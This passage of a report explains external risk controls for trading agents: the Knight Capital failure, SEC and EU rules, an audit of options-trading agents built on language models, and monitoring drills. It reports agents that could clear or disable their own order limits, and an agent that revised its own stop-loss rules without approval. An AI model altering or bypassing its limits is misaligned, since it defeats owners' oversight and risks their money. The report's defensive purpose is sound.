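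| Order router | The small orders may not add up to more than the approved order | Approved size, orders sent, fills | Stop sending and cancel open orders |
| Broker | Credit limit, and checks on the size and price of each order | The customer's account and open orders | Reject new orders |
| Exchange | Price limits and trading halts | Market prices and orders | Suspend trading or a member's access |
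| Monitor of positions already held | Loss-triggered stop | Fills, current prices, the broker's records | Block new orders and call a person |

Old data are easy to miss because a frozen price looks like a calm market. If the feed freezes at $50 while the share falls to $40, a stop that relies on the feed detects no loss and doesn't trigger. Every input needs a timestamp, and the filter should treat any price older than a set age as missing.

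A position can also exceed its cap if fills arrive late and the filter ignores open orders. Suppose an agent starts with no shares and buys $2,000 worth every second, with each fill arriving ten seconds later. Its position reaches about $40,000, twice the cap, before the filter blocks anything. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, addresses this by requiring firms to count every order toward the limit as soon as they send it.

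If the filter fails, the agent should have no other route to the market. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the broker login details only to the filter, so that no orders go out while it is down.

Blocking every order could trap the agent in a losing position. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a trading agent, built on language models, that trades simulated money at live prices. Its code caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day, but the value caps never block an order that closes an option position. This exception is sensible as long as the agent's record of its positions is right. If a stop order at the broker has already sold the agent's 100 shares and the record still shows them, selling them again leaves the agent short 100 shares. After a failure, it is safer to cancel all open orders, get the current holdings from the broker, and sell only what the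 agent still holds.

The right fallback also depends on the domain. For an insulin pump that loses its glucose readings, it would be the preset basal rate, because stopping insulin altogether is dangerous.

A stop that runs in the agent's own software fails whenever that software does. It can also trigger only when the software checks prices, which in AllPath was every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours. A stop order that the broker or exchange already holds can still trigger if the agent's computer crashes.

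### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In 45 minutes, a software fault in its order router built up positions that eventually cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the sequence of events. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

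1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that told this code to stop once a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the code.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg.
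3. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. After the opening, orders with the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders without counting the fills. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.
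5. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg as well.

Knight accumulated about $3.5 billion of unwanted long positions and $3.15 billion of short ones. Many of the trades went into an internal account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders. The total position was more than 3,300 times the limit and, if it built up evenly, passed $2 million in about a second.

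Knight's main risk monitor relied on people watching it, because it sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It didn't display the limits either, so the viewer had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning. Senior staff noticed the positions growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from.

Most of the firm's checks against mistaken orders came before the router, and the fault was in the router. One price check applied to the router's orders, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group once their losses passed a limit, but not for the router.

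The SEC notes that a second technician's check of the installation could have prevented the incident, but that check would have caught only this mistake. A cap on the firm's total position, connected to the router, would have blocked the orders whatever had caused them. The SEC makes a similar criticism of Knight's response to an October 2011 failure, in which a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not review whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

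Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### What the law requires

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, explains that the rule would effectively end "naked" access, in which customers' orders reach an exchange without passing through the broker's controls.

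Under the rule, a broker's controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the whole firm. They must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

These requirements amount to exposure caps at levels the broker chooses, and they don't include a stop on the customer's drawdown. A customer with $10,000 in cash could lose all of it through a series of small orders that each stay within the broker's thresholds, so an agent's owner still needs their own limits.

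The EU standard is more detailed. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to have:

- automatic blocks on orders with prices outside a set range, unusually large orders and excessive numbers of messages
- a counter that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on
- alerts within five seconds of a problem
- a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

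In a published answer on the kill function, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, adds that a firm should be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision (ESMA). But cancelling orders doesn't close positions. If Knight had used such a function after 20 minutes, it would have stopped trading but still owned billions of dollars of shares. The European Commission therefore also requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding positions and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

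Some firms let clients trade directly through the firm's own connection to an exchange. Every client order must then pass through the firm's controls, and only the firm may set or change their limits. The same condition makes a limit external to a learning agent.

Under the EU standard, staff can override a block, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it.

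#### Whether learning agents have different rules

In the EU, learning agents that trade fall under the same rules as other trading algorithms. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) counts strategies driven by machine learning as algorithmic trading, even if a person approves each order, as long as an algorithm chose the price, size or timing. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, a law firm's note, points out that the underlying EU rules don't explicitly mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider its influence in their annual self-assessments.

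The part most relevant to a learning agent concerns retesting. Firms must already retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA lists retraining, changes to risk thresholds and changes to the kill switch among the changes that should make them consider retesting. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

A trading agent that retrains every night could change its behaviour a great deal in a month without any single night's change looking important. To catch this, a firm could give the agent the same test situations after each retraining and compare its proposed positions with those of the last fully tested version. The external limits need less retesting because they stay the same when the agent's policy changes.

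The US position is less settled. According to the personal-finance site Finder, the rules of FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, apply to AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 regulatory report, however, FINRA named autonomous agents as a leading concern, partly because a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm the investor. In June, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an outside AI agent places a trade through a broker. Finder had found no public reply when it wrote its comparison.

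### An audit of options-trading agents

In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, an October 2026 audit of agents that trade options, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined the safeguards of 26 systems built for language models. Of the 22 systems that could place orders, 10 enforced a limit on each order outside the model, such as a cap on its size or value. Another seven had a limit that the agent could clear or disable, and the remaining five had no documented limit of this kind.

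The results differ a lot between groups:

| Group | Systems that can place orders | Systems with a limit the agent can't clear |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers' own interfaces for agents | 8 | 3 |
| Open-source projects with at least 20 stars on GitHub | 7 | 1 |
| Less popular open-source projects | 7 | 6 |
| All | 22 | 10 |

The overall share of 45 per cent is probably too high for the systems people use. Wang and Saxena included every broker interface and every more popular project they found, but chose the less popular projects to show a variety of designs. Without the less popular projects, only 4 of 15 systems had a limit that the agent couldn't clear.

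Other safeguards were rarer. Five systems had full monitoring with a kill switch. Four calculated each order's largest possible loss and enforced a limit on it before sending the order. The loss limit matters most for options, because a cap on the number of contracts doesn't limit the loss on an option sold without cover. Of the 13 systems that could reach an unlimited loss, four enforced a cap on order size.

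Only three of the 26 systems required a person to approve every order in every documented configuration, and 17 could act without any mandatory human step.

The audit scored what public documents and code describe, so a live system may have safeguards that its documents omit, or may have switched off safeguards that they describe. One person scored the first systems, and a language model helped to score and recheck those added later. Wang and Saxena report no measure of how well separate scorers would agree, so another scorer might have judged borderline cases differently.

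### What retail customers can cap

Several US brokers and trading platforms opened accounts to AI agents in 2026. Finder compared the published terms of five of them:

| Platform | What the customer can limit | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The money in a separate account for the agent | A notification for each trade, and the option to disconnect at any time |
| Public | No cap listed | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
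| SoFi, through Composer | The trading rules, set in advance | The customer can test the rules on past data |
| Coinbase | Capital, permitted assets and the size of each trade | A separate sub-account |
| Webull | No cap listed | None listed, and the agent connects to the main account |

Coinbase's list comes closest to the exposure caps an owner would want. Finder lists no drawdown stop or forced reduction at any of the five, so a customer who wants one may have to run it in separate software. All five leave the risk of the agent's investment decisions with the customer.

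A separate account can itself cap an agent's losses. If a customer puts $1,000 in it and the agent can only buy shares with that cash, it can lose at most $1,000. The cap fails if the agent can borrow, sell short or sell uncovered options, because losses can then exceed the deposit. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that the spending limit on an agent's account also cover borrowed money.

An incident outside these platforms shows why the account itself should enforce such caps. In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency. The bot reported that it instead sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars. Its developer's instructions had included "make no mistakes". A cap on each transfer enforced by the software that held the money would have blocked the payment.

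### Halting the whole market

A limit on one agent can't prevent many agents from selling at the same time. In a 2026 speech, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked whether regulators need market-wide guardrails for this case. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank and its partners are considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would restrict or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

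One reason for such a halt is Breeden's argument that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could make prices more volatile under stress. This might happen even if each agent obeys its own limits, and forced reductions can make a fall in prices worse. She also said that a person is unlikely to be able to oversee every action an agent takes. A halt would give people time to find out what is happening and buyers time to arrive.

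Exchanges already have some of these tools. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires EU trading venues to have arrangements for managing volatility, suspending access, and their members' kill functions. A market-wide halt for AI failures would have to add to these tools, perhaps by acting across venues or stopping only certain kinds of trading.

Stopping only AI agents would require regulators to know which orders come from them. Regulators would also struggle to tell within minutes whether a faulty model or real bad news was driving the selling. If the news is real, a halt only delays the fall. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, and selling can move to foreign markets that stay open.

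A halt also disables the limits on individual agents, because a stop can't close a position when nobody can trade. Suppose an agent has wealth of 90 and a floor of 70, and its filter allows a position of 80 on the assumption that the price can fall by at most 25 per cent before the next sale. The price drops 20 per cent, trading halts before the filter can sell, and the shares reopen another 15 per cent lower. The total fall is 32 per cent, which leaves wealth at 64.4, below the floor. When designers estimate the worst fall before the next sale, they should therefore allow for the time a halt might last.

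Restarting is also difficult, because agents that return with the same policies and data may start selling again. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents' design lead to herding. The results could help regulators reduce the risk at its source if the simulated agents resemble the real ones.

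### Records and drills

A limit can stop working without any visible sign. In AllPath, all four live strategies stayed in draft status for days, so the software never activated their stop-losses. Every page still displayed the strategies as normal, and the operator found the problem by hand. The system now labels such strategies "not monitored" and shows when it last checked prices.

In the same system, the agent revised its own trading rules 56 times over five weeks, and the automatic checks rejected none of the revisions. Every revision may have been sound, so this record doesn't prove that the checks would stop a bad one.

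An owner can use four routines to find such failures early:

- **Log every intervention.** Record the proposed order, the order that went out, the limit that changed it, and the age of the data. A sudden silence is a warning. If a filter usually changes 2 per cent of orders, independently of one another, the chance of no changes in 200 orders is under 2 per cent.
- **Test the trigger.** Propose a stake of 0.16 under a cap of 0.10 and check what reaches the broker's test system. Then freeze the price feed, delay the fills and switch off the filter. The EU standard requires firms to test their controls every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months.
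- **Review changes to the level.** A second person should approve each change, and the log should show who made it and why. AllPath's agent could revise the stop-loss rules in its strategy files, and for five weeks those revisions took effect without human approval, so the stops were not external limits in that period.
- **Confirm that the broker has accepted each protective order.** The broker may have rejected a stop order, or the order may have expired or cover only 200 of 300 shares. Compare the broker's list of open orders with the agent's positions after every fill and every restart. A count of stops that fired is no substitute, because a low one, such as the 131 stop-and-target exits in Barton and colleagues' record of 6,400 positions, doesn't show whether the other positions had a stop in place.
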